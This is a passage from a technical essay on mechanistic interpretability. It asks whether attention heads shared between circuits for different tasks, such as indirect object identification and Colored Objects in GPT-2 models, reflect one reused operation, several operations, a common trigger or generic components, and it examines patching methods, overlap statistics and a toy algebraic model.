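# Shared attention heads and the problem of inferring circuit reuse: one operation, several operations, or a common trigger

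## Attention heads, circuits and four ways to read an overlap

A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer, a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Small units called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, usually study one narrow task and search for the few heads that contribute most to the model's performance on it. They call the result a circuit, meaning a small set of components and their connections that causally accounts for a behaviour on a set of prompts.

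Circuits for different tasks often contain the same attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared a task about names with a task about colours, found an overlap of about 78%, and concluded that the model uses much the same process for both. That may well be right, but the overlap alone does not establish it, because the same head could do different work in each task.

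### What a head computes

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and components affect one another only through what they add to it. Besides its attention heads, each layer has an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately and so cannot move information between positions.

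The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write into separate parts of the stream without interacting, and a later component can read one head's output but not the other's.

Write $x_j$ for the residual vector at position $j$. The output that a head adds at position $i$ is

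$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into the head's own small space, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the stream. $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. For each $i$, these shares add up to one over the available positions, which in GPT-2 are position $i$ and those before it. To compute the shares, the head scores each available position by taking the dot product of a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$, then applies a softmax to the scores.

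An attention head has two parts. The QK circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit ($W_O$ and $W_V$) determines what it writes, given what it attends to. (Here "circuit" means a pair of matrices inside one head, which is much smaller than the circuit for a task.) A head copies if its OV circuit maps the vector for "Matthew" to an output that makes "Matthew" more likely as the next token, and does the same for other words. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what it carries.

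The four matrices stay fixed after training, so in one sense a head computes the same function on every prompt, and any difference in what it does across tasks must come from its input vectors. In that sense, a shared head trivially "does the same thing" in two tasks, so the claim is useful only if it means more than this.

### Patching and the contrast prompt

The standard worked example is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", the natural next word is "Matthew". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from templates and measured GPT-2 small's logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

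Activation patching tests whether a given head matters. It uses a second sentence with a different answer, called the contrast prompt, such as "Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew gave a ring to". A researcher runs the model on both sentences and stores every head's output. She then runs the original sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the contrast prompt and letting the rest of the computation go on as usual. If the logit difference shrinks, the head was carrying information that affects the choice between the names.

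It measures the head's total effect, by whatever route. A head in the first layer may reach the answer only by way of heads in layers seven and nine, and activation patching will not reveal that. Path patching isolates one route, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run both sentences and store the activations.
2. Run the original with the sender's output replaced and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver now computes. (Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so a route may pass through them.)
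3. Run the original once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything downstream respond.

The receiver can be the final scores or the queries, keys or values of a later head. Repeating the procedure backwards from the output identifies the components and how they are connected.

The choice of contrast prompt can determine which heads patching detects. When the second "Robert" becomes "Matthew", a name is still repeated, and only its identity and the place of its first occurrence change. A head that signals only that some name has occurred twice will write the same thing in both runs, so patching it will have no effect. Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Peter had fun. Susan gave a ring to". This removes the repetition, so patching detects the head. Neither contrast detects a head that signals only that a name is due next,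 because that is true in every prompt. Two studies with different contrast prompts can therefore disagree about whether a head belongs to a circuit even though both measure correctly.

Ablation, or knockout, is a blunter intervention that removes a head's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues used averages over their three-name sentences.

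### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the scores and identified 26 heads in seven groups. The table lists them in order of processing, using the sentence about Matthew and Robert as the example. "7.3" means head 3 of layer 7, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Attends | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from the word after the first "Robert" back to that "Robert" | records which word came just before |
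| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | from the second "Robert" to the first | marks the repetition and where the first occurrence stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | from the second "Robert" to the word after the first | supplies the same information by another route |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "Robert" | lowers the movers' attention to "Robert" |
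| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the final "to" to "Matthew" | raises the score of the name attended to |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from the final "to" to the names | lowers the score of the name attended to |
| Backup mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from the final "to", to various names | takes over if the movers are gone |

In outline, the early heads detect the repeated name. The inhibition heads then write a signal into the mover heads' queries that steers these heads away from that name, and the mover heads copy the other one. Without this signal, the mover heads would spread their attention over both names.

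Wang and colleagues separated that signal into two components by patching in inhibition outputs from sentences with other names in the same places, or with the same names in swapped places. One component identifies the repeated word, and the other, which has the larger effect, identifies the position where that word first appeared. They coded each component as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, with 0 for an unrelated word, and found that the logit difference is close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × word. When both are reversed, the difference falls to −3.16, so the logit for "Robert" exceeds the logit for "Matthew" by about as much as it had trailed it before.

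"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested several heads outside the indirect object identification task. On random tokens repeated in the same order, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 still attend to the earlier occurrence, so repetition is enough to trigger them without names or grammar. For the name mover heads, the paper passed name vectors through the OV circuit alone. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

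The account has gaps. Knocking out all three movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The 26 heads alone retain 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a search for worst cases found subsets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, compared with the original 3.56. It is therefore somewhat unclear which heads belong to a circuit, and so which heads two circuits share.

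### One head, several jobs

A head is polysemantic if it performs two or more unrelated operations in different contexts. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports a clear case, a head that promotes the next item in a sequence in some contexts and an acronym of earlier words in others.

The usual explanation for such mixing is superposition, in which a component represents more features or operations than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how small networks can benefit from this. The features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so each interferes slightly with the others, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity because superposition is only one hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity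 researchers observe.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that one unit of attention may be spread over several heads, while one head holds parts of several units. If so, the head is the wrong unit for measuring overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating the mixture. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAEs to the outputs of attention heads and takes several unrelated features in one head as evidence that the head has several jobs. The paper concedes that the reverse inference is weaker, because finding only related features does not prove that a head has a single job.

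### Four explanations for one shared head

The colour task in Merullo and colleagues' comparison is Colored Objects. A prompt lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. Suppose a head appears in both the circuit for this task and the IOI circuit.

On the shared-operation reading, the head does the same thing in both tasks, so the overlap is reuse in the sense that interests most researchers. They can then use what they learned about the head in the names task to help predict what it does in the colours task.

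The head could also do unrelated things in the two tasks, which would make the overlap a coincidence of location. This is the several-operations reading, and it is a real possibility if the head is polysemantic. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also warns that a head that several tasks reuse may produce a distinct output for each.

On the shared-trigger reading, the overlap comes from a repeated word in each prompt, "Robert" in one and "pencil" in the other. A head that responds to any repeated word will be active in both, whether or not the tasks have anything else in common, so the overlap may be an accident of how the prompts were written.

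Finally, nearly every task may need the head, which is the generic-component reading. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that a component can be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them, so finding it in a circuit reveals little about that task. A minimal contrast prompt offers some protection because it cancels whatever a head does identically in both runs, but a head that carries many kinds of information forward will also carry the difference between the two prompts.

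One explanation need not cover a whole circuit. The duplicate-token heads might be included because a word is repeated, while the mover heads perform a common operation and some early head contributes to every task. An overlap percentage counts all of these heads together.

### When two operations are the same

For the shared-operation reading to be testable, "same operation" needs conditions that a head could fail. Three follow from the way a head works:

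- It attends under the same condition in both tasks, for example to an earlier occurrence of the current word.
- It applies the same mapping from what it reads to what it writes, for example from a word to a higher score for that word.
- Later components use its output in the same way.

The first concerns the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The induction heads in the IOI circuit show why the third is needed. In the textbook case, when a word appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on repeated random tokens. In IOI they attend by the same rule, but the inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the position where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues say that this function differs from the one first described for induction heads, and that they did not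 work out how it arises.

The third condition also depends on the rest of the network. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same three facts about which arrows exist between points A, B and C, and changed only the instruction, which was to check either for a path from A through B to C or for a direct arrow from A to C. They then pushed one head's output by a fixed amount and measured the effect on later parts of the network. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled the head's influence on one later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238, in standardised units) and reduced its influence on a later point in the residual stream. The push was the same under both instructions, so the difference came from how the rest of the network responded. A head can therefore behave the same way in two tasks and still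 have a different role in each.

Some published criteria come close to this definition. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies heads common to sycophancy and lying, requires a head to rank among the most important on both tasks with disjoint content, and to write directions in the two tasks that align well above a chance baseline. The alignment requirement bears on the second condition. The paper adds causal checks by patching, which bear on the third.

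Whether a head passes still depends on how abstractly one describes the operation. If a mover head's operation is "copy a name", it does something else in Colored Objects, where it copies a colour, but if the operation is "copy the attended word", it does the same thing in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues also looked at prompts such as "The capital of France is", where some of the same movers attend to "France" and promote "Paris". "Copy the attended word" no longer fits, though "bring the answer forward from the attended position" does. The description can be broadened until it is "move information between positions", which is true of every attention head and so can't distinguish one from another.

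Elhage and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tried to define copying in their 2021 framework. Some heads carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying any particular word, and the researchers found several reasonable ways to decide what counts as copying.

The duplicate-token heads are the hardest case. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to choose what to copy, but in IOI the repetition marks what to ignore, while in Colored Objects it leads to what to copy. The operation is the same in both tasks if we describe it as "point to the earlier occurrence", but not if we describe it as "rule out a candidate". There may be no single correct level of description. A workable rule is to fix the description on the first task, then test whether it predicts, on new prompts from the second, where the head attends, what it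 writes and what happens downstream. A description too vague to predict any of these cannot support a claim of reuse.

### A prediction for each reading

If a head performs the same operation in two tasks, its output from one task should still work when inserted into a run of the other. This can be tested with prompts that share no telltale surface pattern across the two tasks and that put the candidate answers in corresponding positions. The inserted output should change the answer in the way the operation implies, so a signal that ruled out the second candidate in the first task should also rule out the second candidate in the other. A head that performs unrelated operations would not produce this consistent change, and a head that responds only to a surface pattern would have no useful output to insert.

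On the several-operations reading, removing the directions that the head writes in one task should damage that task and spare the other, and vice versa. But a head that copies any word writes different directions for "Matthew" and "blue", so a names task and a colours task would show the same pattern even though the operation is the same. The pattern supports the several-operations reading only if it persists when both tasks use the same vocabulary.

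Rewriting the prompts can test for a shared trigger. If a prompt asks for the colour of the "writing tool" instead of the "pencil", the task stays the same but the repetition disappears. If the trigger is repetition, the head should then stop contributing. It should also become active when a repetition that serves no purpose is inserted into unrelated text. The random-token results for heads 0.1 and 3.0 already confirm this second prediction, at least for attention, but they don't show whether Colored Objects needs the repeated word or merely contains it.

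If a component is generic, ablating it should harm other tasks, such as arithmetic or factual recall, about as much as the two tasks under study, and more than ablating a random component of the same type would. A transplant can still succeed when ablation gives this result. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) argues that heads which look specific to one kind of relation partly reflect different uses of a general context-following component. Such a head may perform the same operation in both tasks and in most others. The reuse would then be real, but we would learn little from the overlap about what these two tasks have in common.

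## Counting the heads that two circuits share

Claims of circuit reuse usually start from a count of the attention heads that appear in both tasks' circuits. This count means little until we know how many heads the circuits for two unrelated tasks would share, and how many would appear both times if someone traced the same task's circuit twice.

### Where the 78% comes from

GPT-2 small does badly at Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT2-Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. They first rebuilt the IOI circuit in that model. They generated 1,000 prompts for each task. Every Colored Objects prompt began with a worked example, which made the model always answer with one of the three candidate colours. The contrast prompt was identical except that it asked about a different one of the three objects.

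They then path-patched backwards in three stages, first to the final scores, then to the queries of the mover heads, and then to the values of the heads that steer the movers. At each stage they kept the top 2% of heads. In both tasks, they found duplicate-token and induction heads early in the circuit and mover heads at the end, and many of these heads were the same across the two tasks.

The circuits differ in the middle. IOI relies on three inhibition heads. In Colored Objects, three other heads attend from the last position to the question, mainly to the object and the word "color", and direct the mover heads towards the right answer. Merullo and colleagues call these heads content gatherers. When they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those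 layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The IOI circuit also contains a negative mover head that contributes very little in Colored Objects.

The published count is 25 shared heads out of 32. The 32 are all the heads that appear in at least one of the circuits: the 25, the four that only IOI uses, and the three content gatherers. That implies about 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. The 78% is therefore a Jaccard index, which divides what two sets have in common by everything that either contains:

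$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{25}{32}\approx 0.78$$

The overlap is higher as a share of one circuit, at 86% of IOI and 89% of Colored Objects. The circuit sizes are hard to reconcile with the 2% cut-off, since 2% of 384 heads is about eight, and three stages of eight give at most 24. It is safer to treat the sizes as approximate.

The count also leaves out how much each head matters. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute 28% and 13% of the logit difference in Colored Objects, while head 18.5 matters much more in IOI, but each counts once. The three inhibition heads count as missing from Colored Objects even though they are active there. They attend to the colour words but don't favour the wrong ones, so they add noise, and patching out their signal improves the logit difference by 1–3%. Forcing them and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6%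 to 93.7%. The Colored Objects circuit therefore comes from a model that gets about half the answers wrong, and some of the difference between the circuits may reflect that failure more than any difference between the tasks.

### Why random choice is the wrong baseline

Two independent random draws of 29 and 28 heads from GPT2-Medium's 384 would share about 2.1 heads on average (29 × 28 / 384). The observed 25 is about twelve times that, so chance does not plausibly explain the overlap.

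Two circuits can be expected to share more heads than random draws would, because heads that write directly to the scores tend to sit in late layers and heads that detect repetition in early ones, whatever the task. But this explains only a little of the overlap. Even if both circuits lay entirely within the same eight layers, which hold 128 heads, chance would give only about six shared heads, and the heads named in the paper are spread more widely, from layer 6 to layer 20.

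*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* corrects for chance overlap in its test. It takes the top √N of a model's N heads on each task, so chance predicts about one shared head regardless of model size. It then compares the real overlap with two null distributions, one that draws heads from the whole model and one that shuffles them only within their own layers. This is a better baseline, but it doesn't rule out the generic-component reading, which predicts that heads needed for every task would produce overlap far above chance without revealing anything specific about the two tasks.

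Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because they had noticed that its solution, choosing an answer from a list of distractors, resembled the one for IOI. This is a sensible way to find an example of reuse, but the tasks were picked for their similarity, so the 78% figure doesn't show how much two tasks typically share.

### Two unrelated tasks in the same model

The paper's most useful baseline is in its appendix, where Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two more tasks in GPT2-Medium, using 200 examples each. In greater-than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In world capitals, it completes "The capital of France is". They report that the greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects (22%) and 3 with IOI (17%), and that the world capitals circuit shares 4 of its 16 with both (25%).

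These percentages are not comparable with the 78%. Their denominator is the size of one circuit, while the denominator of the 78% is the union of two. They also include MLP blocks, which make up nine of the 18 components in greater-than and nine of the 16 in world capitals. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain only heads, because the patching method let the MLP blocks recompute, so no MLP block could count as shared. The table below shows the overlaps recalculated for heads alone, using approximate sizes of 29 and 28 heads for the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

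| Pair of tasks | Published figure | Shared heads | Share of the smaller circuit's heads | Share of the union | Shared heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 78% | 25 | 89% | 78% | 2.1 |
| Greater-than and Colored Objects | 22% | 4 | 44% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Greater-than and IOI | 17% | 3 | 33% | 9% | 0.7 |
| World capitals and either | 25% | 4 | 57% | 13% | 0.5 |

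IOI and Colored Objects overlap more than the other pairs on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the denominator. Dividing by the number of heads in the union makes the gap look very large, partly because a seven-head circuit entirely inside a 28-head circuit would score only 25%. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit gives 89% for IOI and Colored Objects and 33–57% for the other pairs.

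The unrelated pairs also share four to eight times as many heads as chance predicts. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a good part of any overlap would appear even if the tasks were unrelated. Elsewhere in the paper, Merullo and colleagues say that preliminary work on these same two kinds of task showed "virtually no overlap" with the IOI circuit, which is hard to reconcile with four heads out of seven.

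Of the 25 shared heads, four are movers that also appear in the world capitals circuit, and three are induction heads that also appear in the greater-than circuit. The other 18 appear in neither reference circuit, so it is not clear that generic components account for most of the overlap. Larger reference circuits might well have included more of the 18.

### The same task, traced twice

Circuits for variants of the same task overlap only partly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of one task that differed in complexity, syntax or domain, and found mean Jaccard overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66. These figures are for the top 5% of connections between components. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, so the overlap in heads would probably be higher.

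*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* counted only the heads that it links to representing the task a prompt poses. On average, two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of these heads.

The 78% overlap between two different tasks is at least as high as the overlap these studies found within a single task. Either the model solves IOI and Colored Objects in nearly the same way, or counting shared heads is too coarse to capture the differences. The studies used different models and different definitions of a circuit, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

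### Circuits that damage every task

Li and Subramani tested the generic-component reading on a larger scale. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a science exam.

Patching every component separately on thousands of prompts would be very slow, so they used two approximations. Both multiply the change in a component's activation between the original and contrast prompts by a gradient, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to that component. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) computes it with modified rules. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

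1. Score every attention head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts for a task.
2. Keep the top 10% for each prompt.
3. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these per-prompt lists.
4. Set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts, first for the circuit's own task and then for the other five.

The per-prompt lists were fairly stable. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of a prompt's list under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. At least under EAP-IG, removing a circuit usually did far more harm than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

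They then asked whether a circuit matters more to its own task than other circuits do. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing other tasks' circuits hurt $A$ (addition or IOI) nearly as much, on average, as removing the circuit that supposedly performs it. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

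The circuits also overlapped heavily, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG. This average includes pairs such as addition and science questions, so it may be weaker evidence of substantial shared machinery than the same overlap between names and colours would be.

The method affected the result more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more when the same method was used for both, at 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. If this holds more widely, some of the overlap that any study finds between tasks comes from using the same method on both. Merullo and colleagues did this too, but they used actual path patching, which may be less prone to the problem than a gradient approximation.

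The prompt format also affected the overlap. Under RelP, the circuit for the multiple-choice colour question overlapped strongly with those for the science questions (0.46 to 0.86), although the subjects are unrelated. In each case the model has to answer with the letter of an option.

Addition was the one clear exception to the lack of specificity. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, then ablated each set separately. For addition, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. On every other task, removing the shared components reduced accuracy the most.

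### Smaller units are specific but unstable

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with the individual neurons inside MLP blocks. The specificity gap rose to 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two ARC sets. But the neurons varied so much from prompt to prompt that the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons listed for a typical prompt, compared with 80–90% for whole components.

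They also tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, which behaved much like neurons, although one might expect features to be both stable and specific. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons, and about zero for whole components. Features recurred across prompts somewhat more often than neurons (17.3% against 9.4%), mostly because of addition, but far less often than components.

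Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 units, a very large drop. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

This makes it harder to test for reuse with small units such as features and neurons. If the features that select "Matthew" differ from those that select "Robert" even within IOI, they will certainly differ from those that select "blue", so a low overlap between features could reflect different words passing through the same operation. The high specificity of neurons could also reflect different words, which weakens it as evidence for the several-operations reading.

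### How much of this applies to attention heads

Attention heads account for less of the overlap between circuits than the headline numbers suggest, because the component-level circuits also include MLP blocks, which account for much of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are 28 of the 700 components, or 4%, but they make up between a quarter and a half of each task's circuit under EAP-IG. In the two Gemma models, they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and nearly every task's circuit includes nearly all of them, so high overlap is almost guaranteed.

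An MLP block is also much larger than a head, so setting several blocks to zero would probably hurt any task, and a small specificity gap is unsurprising. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7), where RelP selected many more heads than EAP-IG did. This is only weak evidence that heads are more specific than MLP blocks, because RelP circuits in the Llama and Qwen models also contained many heads, and their gaps were close to zero. RelP circuits also did only slightly more damage than random sets, so there was little effect for a gap to show up in.

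The neuron and feature results aren't direct evidence about heads either, because the neurons are all in MLP blocks and the features describe the residual stream after a whole layer.

In a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention from the final position to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that are inactive on a given prompt. Head 15.18 sends 74% to the body of the prompt, where it attends most to names in IOI, digits in addition, and truth values in Boolean logic. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels.

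Each of the six circuits contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, so three is not many. Very few heads in this model fit the strict generic-component reading, in which every task needs the head.

The published tables also allow a rough estimate of how many heads IOI shares with a single other task. The IOI circuit in this model has about 39 heads and 21 MLP blocks, and it shares 28 components with the average other task. All six circuits share 14 MLP blocks and IOI has only 21, so 14 to 21 of the 28 are MLP blocks. The remaining 7 to 14 are heads, which is 18–36% of IOI's heads. Chance would give about two, so the overlap is several times chance, much as it is for the reference tasks in GPT2-Medium, but it is far below the 86% of IOI's heads that Colored Objects shares. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but both studies suggest that generic heads explain some of the 78%,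 though probably not most of it.

The result also fits better with *Shared Lexical Task Representations*, which found that unrelated tasks such as translation often use a different set of heads. The two papers seem to conflict only if Li and Subramani's overlap figures refer to heads.

Li and Subramani suggest that low specificity might not be a defect, because training may favour operations that a model can use in many settings. One case they give is learning from examples in a prompt, which probably works because the model applies the same retrieval steps to new material. If so, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake. I think this is right as far as it goes, but the specificity test can't distinguish a head that performs one useful operation everywhere from a head that performs a different operation in every task, because ablating either would give the same result.

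### Closely related tasks

Other studies started from tasks that ought to share an operation. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. One prompt, for example, gives three people's birth months in order and stops before the fourth. They ablated one component at a time, replacing its output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences, and discarded the component if the remaining circuit kept at least 80% of the logit difference.

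Four heads were important in all three tasks. The table gives the performance lost when each one is removed.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

This is more informative than a count of shared heads because it shows how much each task depends on each head. Wang and colleagues traced IOI in the same model, so we can also check these heads against an unrelated circuit. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which include 0.1, a duplicate-token head, but not 4.4, 7.11 or 9.1. Head 0.1 may be in the sequence circuits because the sequence prompts repeat phrases such as "was born in", or because the model needs it for most tasks. Although it has the largest single effect in the table, its presence in all three circuits is therefore weak evidence of an operation specific to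 sequences.

Besides looking at overlap, Lan and colleagues gave the model a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order. Head 4.4 attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, which suggests that it responds to adjacent members of an ordered sequence rather than simply to words of the same kind. This attention pattern supports a shared operation in a way that the head's presence on three lists could not.

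Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested directly whether overlap predicts shared function. They trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, repeating or reversing a string, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps as few individual activations as possible and holds the rest at their averages. They then ran each resulting circuit on the other operations.

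Most pairs had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits range from 13% to 39% of the model's activations, so the overlap expected by chance varies too, and it follows from the sizes. Three pairs show how poorly overlap predicts what a circuit can do:

| Circuits | Jaccard overlap | Expected by chance | First circuit's accuracy on the second task | Second circuit's accuracy on the first task |
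|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | 0.09 | 90% | 0% |
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 0.09 | 1% | 27% |
| Prepend and append | 0.46 | 0.22 | 64% | 0% |

The repeat circuit can copy almost perfectly, though it overlaps only modestly with the copy circuit. The reverse and swap circuits overlap much more, but neither does the other's task well. Transfer also often works in only one direction, which a Jaccard index cannot show because its value is the same in both directions.

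Even a transfer score can mislead. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is 1 when a circuit's output distribution matches the full model's. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. But copying and swapping produce the same symbols except at the ends of the string, and the circuit scored 0.01 at the positions where the correct outputs differ, because it was still copying. The same problem could arise in language tasks if the same default answer happens to be correct for both tasks.

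These circuits consist of single activations in a model trained only on string operations, so the numbers don't carry over to heads in GPT-2. The failed transfers may also be partly artificial, because each circuit kept the averages from its original task when it ran on a new task.

### What a count can settle

A high overlap is evidence against the generic-component reading if unrelated tasks, traced by the same method in the same model, share much less. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits meet that standard reasonably well, based on a comparison with two small reference circuits. The count cannot distinguish between the other three readings, because a shared head adds one to the total whether it performs one operation in both tasks, performs two unrelated operations, or responds to a repeated word in both prompts. Mohapatra and Bassett add that a shared head may respond to different facts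 in each task, which the count would not show either.

A low overlap is even harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two bigger models. The two sets shared five heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet when they examined GPT2-XL's top IOI heads on Colored Objects, four acted as movers in both tasks and one as a negative mover. GPT2-XL seems to have many heads that can copy, and the two tasks rely on different ones. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* similarly reports that searches on different relation tasks returned different sets of heads, but that a common component still transferred across families of relations. Two circuits can therefore perform the same operation with few or no important heads in common.

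Counting shared heads by role is more informative than giving a single percentage. In GPT2-Medium, the shared heads are mostly those that detect a repeated word and those that copy the answer, called mover heads. For the step in between, which controls where the mover heads attend, Merullo and colleagues name three inhibition heads in one task and three content gatherers in the other, with none in common. The 78% overlap is compatible with a model that begins and ends both tasks in the same way but chooses between the candidates differently.

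## What a single head can compute: algebra and toy models

Patching gives a head one number per task, but the head's output is a vector with dozens of dimensions. A head can therefore score highly on two tasks while writing something different in each.

### Two directions in one head

Take a head whose internal space has only two dimensions, so that everything it writes is a combination of two perpendicular directions in the residual stream, $e_1$ and $e_2$. In task A, it attends to a token that carries feature $a$ and writes 3 units along $e_1$. In task B, it attends to a token that carries an unrelated feature $b$ and writes 2 units along $e_2$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one OV circuit can do both:

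$$W_O W_V = 3\,e_1 a^\top + 2\,e_2 b^\top$$

For a token that contains only $a$, the second term is zero, and for a token that contains only $b$, the first is.

Suppose the contrast prompt for each task lacks the feature, and the head writes nothing there. The patching score is then approximately

$$s \approx g \cdot \Delta h$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts and $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. Later components read $e_1$ in task A and $e_2$ in task B, so $g$ is $(1,0)$ in A and $(0,1)$ in B. The scores are

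$$s_A = (1,0)\cdot(3,0) = 3, \qquad s_B = (0,1)\cdot(0,2) = 2$$

If the full logit difference is 4 in each task, this head belongs in both circuits. But its outputs in the two tasks, $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, have a cosine similarity of zero. The table compares this head with one that writes along $e_1$ in both tasks, where later components read $e_1$ in both.

| Measurement (task A, task B) | Head that writes two directions | Head that writes one direction |
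|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
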